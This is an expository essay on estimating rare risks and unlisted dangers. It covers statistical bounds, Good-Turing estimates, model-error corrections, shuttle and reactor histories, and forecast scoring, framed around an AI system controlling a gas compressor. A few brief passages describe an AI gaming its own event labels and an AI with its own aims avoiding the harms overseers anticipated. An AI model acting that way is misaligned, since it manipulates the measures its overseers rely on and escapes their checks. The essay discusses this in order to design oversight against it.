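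The two columns are more consistent than they look. Under Laplace's assumption, p has a 95% chance of being below a value very close to 3/n, so the columns show the average and the upper end of nearly the same distribution. Calculating an expected loss requires the average. Laplace's rule is weakest when there are few trials. With none, it gives the first restart a one-half probability of harm, which no engineer believes, and its answers for small n mostly reflect that starting assumption.

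Counting has a great advantage over an event tree because it doesn't require a list of risks. If the log records any serious injury as harm, a clean restart is evidence against every cause of immediate injury, including causes that nobody has imagined. But counting can miss slow harm. A restart that starts a crack in a pipe is logged as clean, even if the pipe bursts a month later.

The bound also assumes that nobody resets the accident count to zero. One accident in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so claiming 0.0006 would require about 7,900 restarts. Operators may prefer to repair the cause, keep the old total of trials and ignore the accident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failure gives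 confidence that it hasn't.

Their main question was whether tests could ever justify the most demanding safety requirements, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems on civil aircraft. That figure is less extravagant than it sounds, since it still leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini assumed a constant failure rate and no prior knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

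t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Somebody would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of running for another billion. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million must have expected something close to a million before the test.

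Other kinds of evidence don't establish such extreme reliability either. A good record for the development method helps only a little. After eight successful projects, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 10% chance of missing its target. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program adds less safety than it would if their failures were independent. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, and that description may not match the plant. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such reliability for complex software. Engineers might achieve it, but they wouldn't know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

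Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged that it still held. They rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now about whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program judging its results was correct. The same doubt applies to AI systems, because developers can simulate 66,000 restarts far more easily than they can observe them. A simulated plant can only have the accidents that its programmers made possible, so a simulation without accidents is very weak evidence about unlisted risks.

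A few real trials are better used to test the early steps of the chain. The tree predicts a flammable mixture in one restart in 50. About 150 test restarts without one would put the upper bound at 0.02, and far more mixtures than predicted would reveal a mistake before anyone was hurt.

### Kinds of event not yet seen

A log of restarts records many problems besides accidents, such as sticking valves, false alarms and strange vibrations. The rate at which new kinds of problem appear in the log is evidence about how many have yet to appear.

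Alan Turing found a way to use this evidence during the Second World War, while he was breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount that the Germans chose three-letter groups from a book, and that whoever opened it tended to land on the same groups again, for example where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next group was one already used. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

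P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

This works because an observation that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such observations is therefore a natural estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. McAllester and Schapire show that on average this estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n, where n is the number of observations in the log.

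Suppose a company has a log of 2,000 restarts at similar plants, each labelled either as normal or with the kind of trouble that occurred, and six kinds of trouble appear exactly once. The chance that the next restart brings a new kind of trouble is about 6/2,000 = 0.003. That is five times the estimated probability of an explosion, but most new kinds of trouble are harmless. If one in a hundred were fatal, unlisted events would add 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003 to the probability of death, about two thirds as much as the whole chain. The company can't estimate the "one in a hundred" from the log, because it has no data on the consequences of events that haven't happened.

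Nor is the 0.003 itself secure. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

true chance ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

The constant is the sum of three margins: √3 for unseen kinds that are each more probable than 1/n, √2 for rarer ones, and √2 for random error in the estimate. Each margin can fail with probability δ/3. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is 4.09. With 2,000 restarts the margin is 4.56 × √(4.09/2,000) = 0.206, so the upper bound is 0.209. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the next restart has at most about a one in five chance of bringing something new. Reducing the margin to 0.003 would take about 9.5 million restarts.

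The bound is wide partly because it has to hold for every possible pattern of rare and common events. A more typical measure of error is the average squared error, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst case for the Good-Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 2,000 restarts, this corresponds to an error of about 0.018, still six times the estimate. The paper also proves that no method can have a worst case below 0.25/n, or an error of about 0.011 here, so a better formula can't make up for such a short log. In a favourable case, where there are many unseen kinds of event and all of them are very rare, the six singletons behave like any small random count. The count could then plausibly have been twelve, which gives an upper limit of about 0.006. That figure is reasonable for planning, but it depends on an assumption about events that nobody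 has seen.

The 3/n bound is valid only for a kind of trouble chosen before looking at the data, so applying it to each kind missing from the log does not avoid the problem. With 2,000 restarts, the bound for a single kind is 0.0015. If there are 500 kinds of event, each with probability 0.002, about nine will be missing after 2,000 observations. The bound will be wrong for all nine, because the analyst picked them for being missing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) constructs intervals that correct for this selection and shows that they need not widen as the number of possible kinds grows.

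The estimate also depends on how events are labelled. If clerks put every odd event under "other fault", no kind will appear only once and the estimated chance of a surprise will be zero. If they describe each event in enough detail, every event becomes unique and the estimate approaches 1. An AI system that labels its own log could move the estimate anywhere between these extremes. Someone else should therefore settle the categories in advance, as with the baseline for harm.

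The method suits software testing better, because tests are easy to run in large numbers. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed in 2018 that engineers treat testing like a survey of species. A program called a fuzzer feeds random inputs to the software, and each part of the code that an input reaches counts as a species. Engineers can then use the number of species seen only once to estimate how likely the next input is to reach something new. With millions of inputs, even a cautious margin becomes small. But many modern fuzzers use what they have found to change the inputs they generate. Böhme and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for these fuzzers, the ordinary estimates of remaining risk are substantially too low.

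### When the next run is unlike the last

The method has trouble with learning fuzzers because its central premise, as McAllester and Ortiz state it, is that the next item comes from the same fixed distribution that produced the sample. The 3/n bound and Laplace's rule share this premise, and a new plan violates it.

The cautious operators' log is an example, since it has no unpurged restarts at the high gas readings that occur one time in ten. Their thousand clean restarts limit the probability of an accident to 0.003 at low readings and set no limit at all at high ones. If the control system restarts at any reading, the most that the log can guarantee is

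0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The true figure is surely much lower, but the log can't show it.

Updating an AI system can matter as much as changing the plant, because the updated system may handle familiar restarts identically but respond differently to a rare combination of readings. Littlewood and Strigini explain why unexpected behaviour is harder to rule out for software than for a steel beam. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles two similar inputs correctly can fail on one between them. They also looked for a way to use confidence in old products to justify confidence in new ones, but found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

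If the plan consists mostly of familiar steps, some of the old evidence still applies. For example, operators may have opened the same valve 10,000 times but never skipped the purge. The record then limits the risk from the valve under its usual conditions, and the uncertainty is mostly about the missing purge and how it affects the other steps. Searching those for unlisted risks is a much smaller task than searching the whole plan, but the valve's clean record doesn't cover opening it onto a mixture of gas and air.

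### Doubt about the argument itself

When no record fits, the probability comes entirely from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a report claiming a one in a billion chance of disaster really gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

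P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

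For the compressor, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits an important path to an accident, and that the probability of death is then 0.001. The probability of death becomes

0.95 × 0.0000455 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000043 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.000093

This is about twice the original figure, and more than half of it comes from a path nobody has described. At $13 million per death, the correction adds about $620 to the expected loss of $2,242.

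To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide them into three parts. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation produces the number. If errors in the calculation are unrelated to the rest, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

If the compressor's three factors were 0.999, 0.96 and 0.99, their product would be about 0.95, leaving a 5% chance of a flaw. The physics of burning gas is well established, so most of the doubt is about the model, which assumes that this enclosure has one fan and no other way for gas to collect.

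All three parts have failed in practice. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin used theory that didn't yet include radioactivity to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

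Failure rates are harder to find than examples of failure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. Neither papers nor drug administrations closely resemble safety assessments, and a paper can contain serious errors and never be retracted. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that an ordinary argument has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw.

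The main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis estimated that the collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had a chance below 2 in a billion per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. The analysis needed about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. After the collider had run for five years, critics found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only observe a planet that had survived. The corrected risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

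*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same concern to law. It notes that a physicist who had assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Nor is a page of an AI system's reasoning reliable enough to support an estimate that the chance of harm is one in a billion.

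The obvious objection is that the added terms are guesses. For the restart, they matter a great deal:

| Probability of death per restart | Death 0.0001 if flawed | Death 0.001 if flawed | Death 0.01 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a flaw | 0.000046 | 0.000055 | 0.000145 |
| 5% chance of a flaw | 0.000048 | 0.000093 | 0.00054 |
| 20% chance of a flaw | 0.000056 | 0.00024 | 0.0020 |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 40, so someone who wants a particular decision can pick the cell that supports it. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is usually the hardest term to estimate, but they reply that even crude values change how a very small estimate should be read. Leaving the terms out is also a guess, since it amounts to setting the chance of a flaw at zero. This is a persuasive reason to include the terms, and the table suggests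 doing so by showing the range of answers and checking whether the decision changes within it.

Ord and colleagues are less convincing when they apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they call it overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument. But a flaw in a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. It only takes the reader back to what was reasonable to believe before the proof, and most speculative disasters deserve a low probability even then. The compressor is different because unpurged machines are a known hazard and people elsewhere have died through paths like the missing one.

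The correction can also lower the estimate. If a report claims a probability of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. But the compressor's 0.0000455 is large enough that a flaw could easily have made it too high, for example if blast injuries in the enclosure are rarer than the tree assumes. An assessor who adds a term for omitted dangers should also check whether the listed ones are exaggerated.

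A second argument can reduce the doubt if it could still be right when the first is wrong. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider contained three arguments. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that, if they didn't, known physics suggests they couldn't lose their electric charge quickly, and unless they did, the collider's black holes could be dangerous only if those that cosmic rays make in nature were too. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the planet's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. For the restart, a fault tree and a separate physical test of the enclosure would support each other in this way, but two fault trees based on the same drawing of the enclosure would not.

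### What happened with the space shuttle

The space shuttle is a rare case where people can compare early risk estimates with a long record. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

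Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th, and the 24 before it had all returned. From that record, the upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle is 12% per flight at 95% confidence, and Laplace's rule estimates the chance at 1 in 26. The record was far too short to support 1 in 100,000. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

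Around the time of the last space shuttle flights in 2011, NASA analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to recalculate how risky those had been. They estimated a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight, compared with about 1 in 90 at the end. At 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8%. The risk barely improved during those flights. It fell mainly after each of the two accidents, once engineers had learned what to fix.

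Both shuttle accidents came from dangers that someone had already listed, but with far too low a probability. Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on flights before the Challenger accident, and Feynman objected that NASA had taken each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle many times before it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

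This is why Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, who worked on NASA's safety methods, wrote in 2016 of "unknown and underappreciated" risks together. They used the histories of spacecraft, reactors and aircraft to develop a margin between a system's calculated risk and its likely actual risk. In a simple version, if the limit is 1 in 150 and experience suggests that omitted and underrated risks are as large as the calculated ones, the calculated risk has to be below 1 in 300. The same allowance would double the probability of death in the compressor example from 0.0000455 to 0.000091, which is almost the figure from the formula for model error.

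Such a margin is better supported than a guess because it comes from systems that have both early estimates and later records. It still relies on comparing unlike things. A gas compressor is far more familiar than the first shuttle was, and an AI system that invents a new procedure for the compressor may be less familiar than either. Analysts should reduce the margin as a system builds up a record under the same conditions, and restore it when the conditions change.

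### Putting a price on losses without precedent

An allowance covers unlisted risks as a lump. It gives nobody a reason to check a particular pipe. The alternative is to make the list longer, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a standing procedure for doing so in the case of advanced AI. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. The procedure moves events from the last group into the second:

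1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, with the actors, the sequence of events and the points where someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates with anything that happens in the real world meanwhile.
4. The agency combines the results into a revised estimate of the total risk.
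5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The model is an American exercise in terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to report their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like this attack had ever happened, but the insurers could estimate their losses because they knew which buildings they insured.

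Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by relying on history alone. If an imagined event has a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the estimate is too low by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ. The frequency can also be measured per restart. Suppose underwriters estimate that the burst pipe in the next building would happen once in 100,000 restarts and cost 50 million dollars, an expected loss of 500 dollars per restart. If the control system had a 20% chance of considering it unaided, its estimate would be too low by an average of 0.8 × 500 = 400 dollars per restart.

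Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is the best idea in the proposal. A vivid story makes its events seem likely, and people who didn't write it can more easily say that it almost certainly won't happen. But the quality of the estimates still depends on how well calibrated the underwriters are, and the Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of their task. Insurers in that exercise were asked mainly for losses, which they could work out from their own records. They weren't asked how likely the bomb was. A story that specifies the street corner and the hour has a probability close to zero, so the underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar events. The classes for different stories could easily overlap, and the same danger would then be counted twice.

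Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so that these errors only make the result less precise. That assumption favours the method, because frightened underwriters could overestimate the loss in every scenario, and complacent ones could underestimate it. They also warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underrate the ones still missing. The procedure does not estimate what remains unimagined. Comparing lists from independent teams would give a rough indication, because if most scenarios appear on only one team's list, another team would probably add many more.

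The procedure has a further difficulty when the danger is an AI system with aims of its own, because the system may avoid the harmful actions that its overseers have described and prepared for, and choose one that they haven't. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret from it, although this makes them harder for people to share and criticise. In the ordinary gas plant, it is better to share the scenarios with the control system, which can check the pipe in the next building only if someone has told it about the danger.

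## Stating certainty and checking it against outcomes

A control system that has allowed for doubtful probabilities and unlisted risks still has to report the result to its operators. If it reports that an action carries "a 1% risk, with 90% certainty", they could understand this in at least three ways.

The 90% may refer to a credible interval, a range that the system gives a 90% probability of containing the true frequency. If the median is 1% and the system is 90% sure that this is within a factor of 3 of the true frequency, the interval runs from 0.33% to 3%. The phrase may instead mean an upper bound at 90% confidence. About 230 trials without harm would support an upper bound of 1%, but Laplace's rule would give an average less than half as high. The 90% may also describe the quality of the evidence, meaning that the analysis has a 90% chance of being sound. In that case the operators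 also need a separate estimate of how likely harm is if the analysis is wrong.

| Meaning of "90% certainty" | Probability of harm next time |
|---|---|
| The true frequency is between 0.33% and 3% | 1.25% |
| The true frequency is at most 1%, after 230 clean trials | 0.43% |
| The analysis has a 90% chance of being sound | anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9% |

An operator who refuses any action with more than a 1% probability of harm would refuse the first, allow the second and be unable to decide about the third. The system should therefore state which quantity the 90% refers to, and describe the quality of the evidence separately.

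### Likelihood and confidence in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales to express certainty. The likelihood scale gives each term a probability range. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numerical values. Authors choose a confidence level by judging how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree.

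American intelligence standards also attach ranges to likelihood words, but the ranges are different, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80%. They forbid analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Kutej and Rass make the same distinction in risk management, treating uncertainty as a qualifier of the confidence in an estimate. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last matters most for the compressor's ventilation fault, because a technician could settle the question by testing the fan.

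Readers often interpret words about probability differently from how the writer meant them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues later asked volunteers to put numbers on sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' numbers were less extreme than the official ranges, and for "very likely" they were often well below the official 90%. Printing the range beside each phrase helped more than a separate key did. Budescu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 countries.

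Experts have the same trouble. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven professional teams that analysed the same plant and found that the teams differed over what counted as a "likely event" or a "catastrophic event".

Neither official scale suits rare harms anyway, so a system that reports on them has to use numbers. On the IPCC's scale, the compressor's probability of ignition (0.002) and its probability of death (0.0000455) are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 44 times the second.

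### Calibration and scoring rules

Numerical probabilities can mislead as much as words if the forecaster is poor. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happens. An evaluator can check calibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how many of the events occurred.

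A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful. In the earlier example, an unpurged restart produces a flammable mixture with probability 0.155 when the gas reading is high and 0.005 when it is low. A forecaster who ignores the reading and says 0.02 every time is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who uses the reading and says 0.155 or 0.005 is also perfectly calibrated, but only this one can tell the operators which restarts are more dangerous.

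Scoring rules reward both qualities. They give each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. For a forecast f, the two common rules are

Brier score = (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic score = −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

The forecaster who ignores the gauge has an average Brier score of 0.0196, and the one who reads it has 0.0176, which is better because the score is a penalty.

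Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The absolute difference between f and o is not a proper rule. If harm has a probability of 0.01, a forecaster who always says zero has an average penalty of 0.01, while one who says 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.0198. Developers who trained an AI system on that rule would teach it to give rare harms a probability of zero.

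Now suppose that the true probability of harm is 0.01 and a forecaster says 0.001:

| Rule and forecast | Penalty if harm occurs | Penalty if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.009981 |
| Brier, 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.009900 |
| Logarithmic, 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.0701 |
| Logarithmic, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0101 | 0.0560 |

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for judging forecasts of rare harms. If a harm has a 1% chance of happening, forecasting 0.1% worsens the average Brier score by less than 1% but the average logarithmic score by 25%. The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is small, while the logarithmic score is sensitive to their ratio. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

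### Too few accidents to score

These averages emerge only over many trials. Until the first accident, the forecaster who says 0.001 has the better record under either rule. With the logarithmic score, a single accident cancels the lead gained over about 254 trials without one.

| Trials | Chance that the forecaster who says 0.001 is ahead, logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | 4% | 12% |
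| 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

Rarer harms require proportionally more trials. Suppose the probability that a compressor restart causes a death is 0.0000455, and one system states this correctly while a rival states a tenth of it. An evaluator would need about 110,000 restarts to have the same 96% chance of seeing the better system ahead on the logarithmic score, which would take 300 years at one restart a day. A hundred plants that pooled their records could do it in three years, if their compressors and crews were similar enough.

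Evaluators can instead score predictions of precursors, which are more common than accidents. A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't, such as a flammable mixture that forms and then disperses. If the true probability of a mixture is 0.02 and the rival estimate is 0.002, then 250 restarts, or about eight months, would distinguish the two as well as 110,000 restarts would when scoring accidents.

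Precursors can also expose an error in the structure of the chain. The first event tree gave a probability of 0.2 that a worker was nearby, but during a ventilation fault the probability is 0.9. This mistake left out nearly three quarters of the risk of death. Faults occur in one restart in a hundred, so the plant should expect about five in 500 restarts. If a technician came each time, a system that had estimated 0.2 would have a total logarithmic penalty of 8.0, against 0.5 for one that had estimated 0.9, and the plant would have found the mistake.

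The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used precursors since 1979, when it began to calculate how close each serious incident had come to damaging a reactor core. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 shows why precursors matter. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but the operators isolated the leak in time. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half of the core melted.

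However, a good score on precursors doesn't validate the whole chain. A system could predict mixtures very well and still be badly wrong about what an explosion does to a person, because none of the precursors it was scored on involved an explosion.

### Weighting experts by their record

When the later steps depend on expert judgement, an analyst can test the experts on other questions. Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for this at Delft. Each expert answers the questions of interest together with about ten seed questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst has or soon will have. For every quantity the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The expert's calibration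 score is

calibration = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each range, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true value falls in each outer range and four fall in each inner range, for a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three true values fall in each outer range and two in each inner range, for a score of 0.0018. Cooke's method weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the first gets 99.6%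 of the weight. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts below it.

The most important test of the weights is on questions that the analyst did not use to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and checking them on the rest. In 26 of the studies, the weighted answers did better than a simple average of the experts' answers on calibration and information combined. The gain came from information, since the weighted answers were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated. That is a doubtful tradeoff for a safety estimate, where an overly narrow range can be worse than a wide one.

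An earlier test by the decision analyst Robert Clemen was less favourable. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and the weighted group did better in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Ten questions is also a small sample. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so two such experts' scores would differ by more than a factor of ten about one time in ten. The method is good at detecting badly overconfident experts but much less reliable at ranking good ones. Even a good expert on pumps may know little about a danger for which nobody has data.

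### The 1975 reactor study

Nuclear power has the longest record against which to check a full assessment. The 1975 reactor study WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Wellock writes that earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and that one official wondered whether the government dared attempt such a study before it knew how.

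Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study three years later in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the NRC's summary, they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it greatly understated the error bounds. They also found it too unclear for outside reviewers to follow easily. The physicist Harold Lewis, who led the group, nevertheless said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that they had commended the method. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC then said that it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable.

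Others were willing to say which way the figures erred, but they disagreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that WASH-1400's mean was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. In 1982 the same company took part in a study of precursors, events that could have led to a core melt. That study found that WASH-1400's figures had been too low. The industry's safety institute replied that the new figures were about 30 times too high. The precursors were on record, but analysts still had to estimate how often each kind would have gone on to melt a core.

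Whether experience refutes WASH-1400's estimate of one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years depends on which reactors count as similar to those it studied. By one count, the world's reactors had suffered eight such accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900, which is about ten times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right for all of them, the chance of eight or more accidents would have been roughly one in a million. But WASH-1400 studied two American plants, and the world's reactors include very different designs, such as Chernobyl's. Among American light-water power reactors, the type it covered, only Three Mile Island has had a core-damage accident, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one was about one in five.

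The study did better at identifying what could cause an accident. It found that small leaks of coolant were a more likely cause of a meltdown than large ones and that operators' mistakes mattered, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both. But it also dismissed tsunamis as a negligible risk, on the grounds that designers had to allow for the largest waves. Even since Fukushima, Japanese operators' assessments have generally put the probability of core damage at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year, well below the figures for comparable plants abroad.

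### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

We can't tell bad luck from bad analysis from a reactor's record. The European Commission's research centre tried another test, asking several teams to analyse the same plant. In the first exercise, between 1988 and 1990, the results of 11 teams differed greatly, for reasons the organisers couldn't trace in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). The second exercise, from 1998 to 2001, is the one Lauridsen and colleagues reported. Its seven teams, including Britain's safety regulator and the Dutch research institute TNO, visited an ammonia store and received the same documents. Six of them estimated frequencies for a shared list of accidents.

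The highest estimate for the rupture of one pipe was 20,000 times the lowest. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe and different hours of use, and some had left out valves or causes of failure that others counted. The organisers then fixed the lengths and hours, and the teams calculated again.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
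| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Major leak from the feeding pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Failure of the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as about one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. This understates the spread, because estimates for three more of the eleven accidents still differed by factors of about 250 to 3,100. The teams disagreed more about the truck's tank after the second round, because one team's figure rose more than 600-fold. The outlier for the unloading arm came from a team that had split the failure into four causes. Published data covered only one of them, and the team's guesses about the other three made up most of the total.

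The teams' estimates of the consequences varied as well. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill one person in a hundred ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner who relied on a single team would not have known about this disagreement. That team's error range might not have revealed it, because an earlier European exercise on system reliability had found that each team's range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

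All the teams identified the most important hazards. Of the teams that used probabilities, nearly all agreed on the most likely accidents, and all agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. The seventh team counted safety barriers instead of estimating probabilities, and it ranked that rupture among the most likely accidents. It ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm, which most of the other teams put near the top, among the least likely. Counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. Without probabilities, the seventh team's estimates were therefore still unreliable, and its ranking disagreed with the others'.

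### What the record supports

This history could mean that the totals are too unreliable to use. Competent professionals working from the same documents gave estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and reviewers on opposite sides of the WASH-1400 dispute agreed that its ranges were too narrow.

On the other reading, the method's main purpose was always to find out how a plant could fail and what to fix first, not to produce a total. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in a report for the NRC, describe it as "at heart, a systems modeling-based analytical approach". Garrick (2001), in *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*, summarises a meeting at which practitioners credited the method with better maintenance, fewer shutdowns and lower predicted core-damage frequencies at nuclear plants. The lower frequencies are weak evidence, since the predictions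 come from the method itself. Most of the speakers also made their living from it. They rejected the idea that only the insights matter, and argued that numbers turn perceptions into action, provided that the analyst quantifies the uncertainty.

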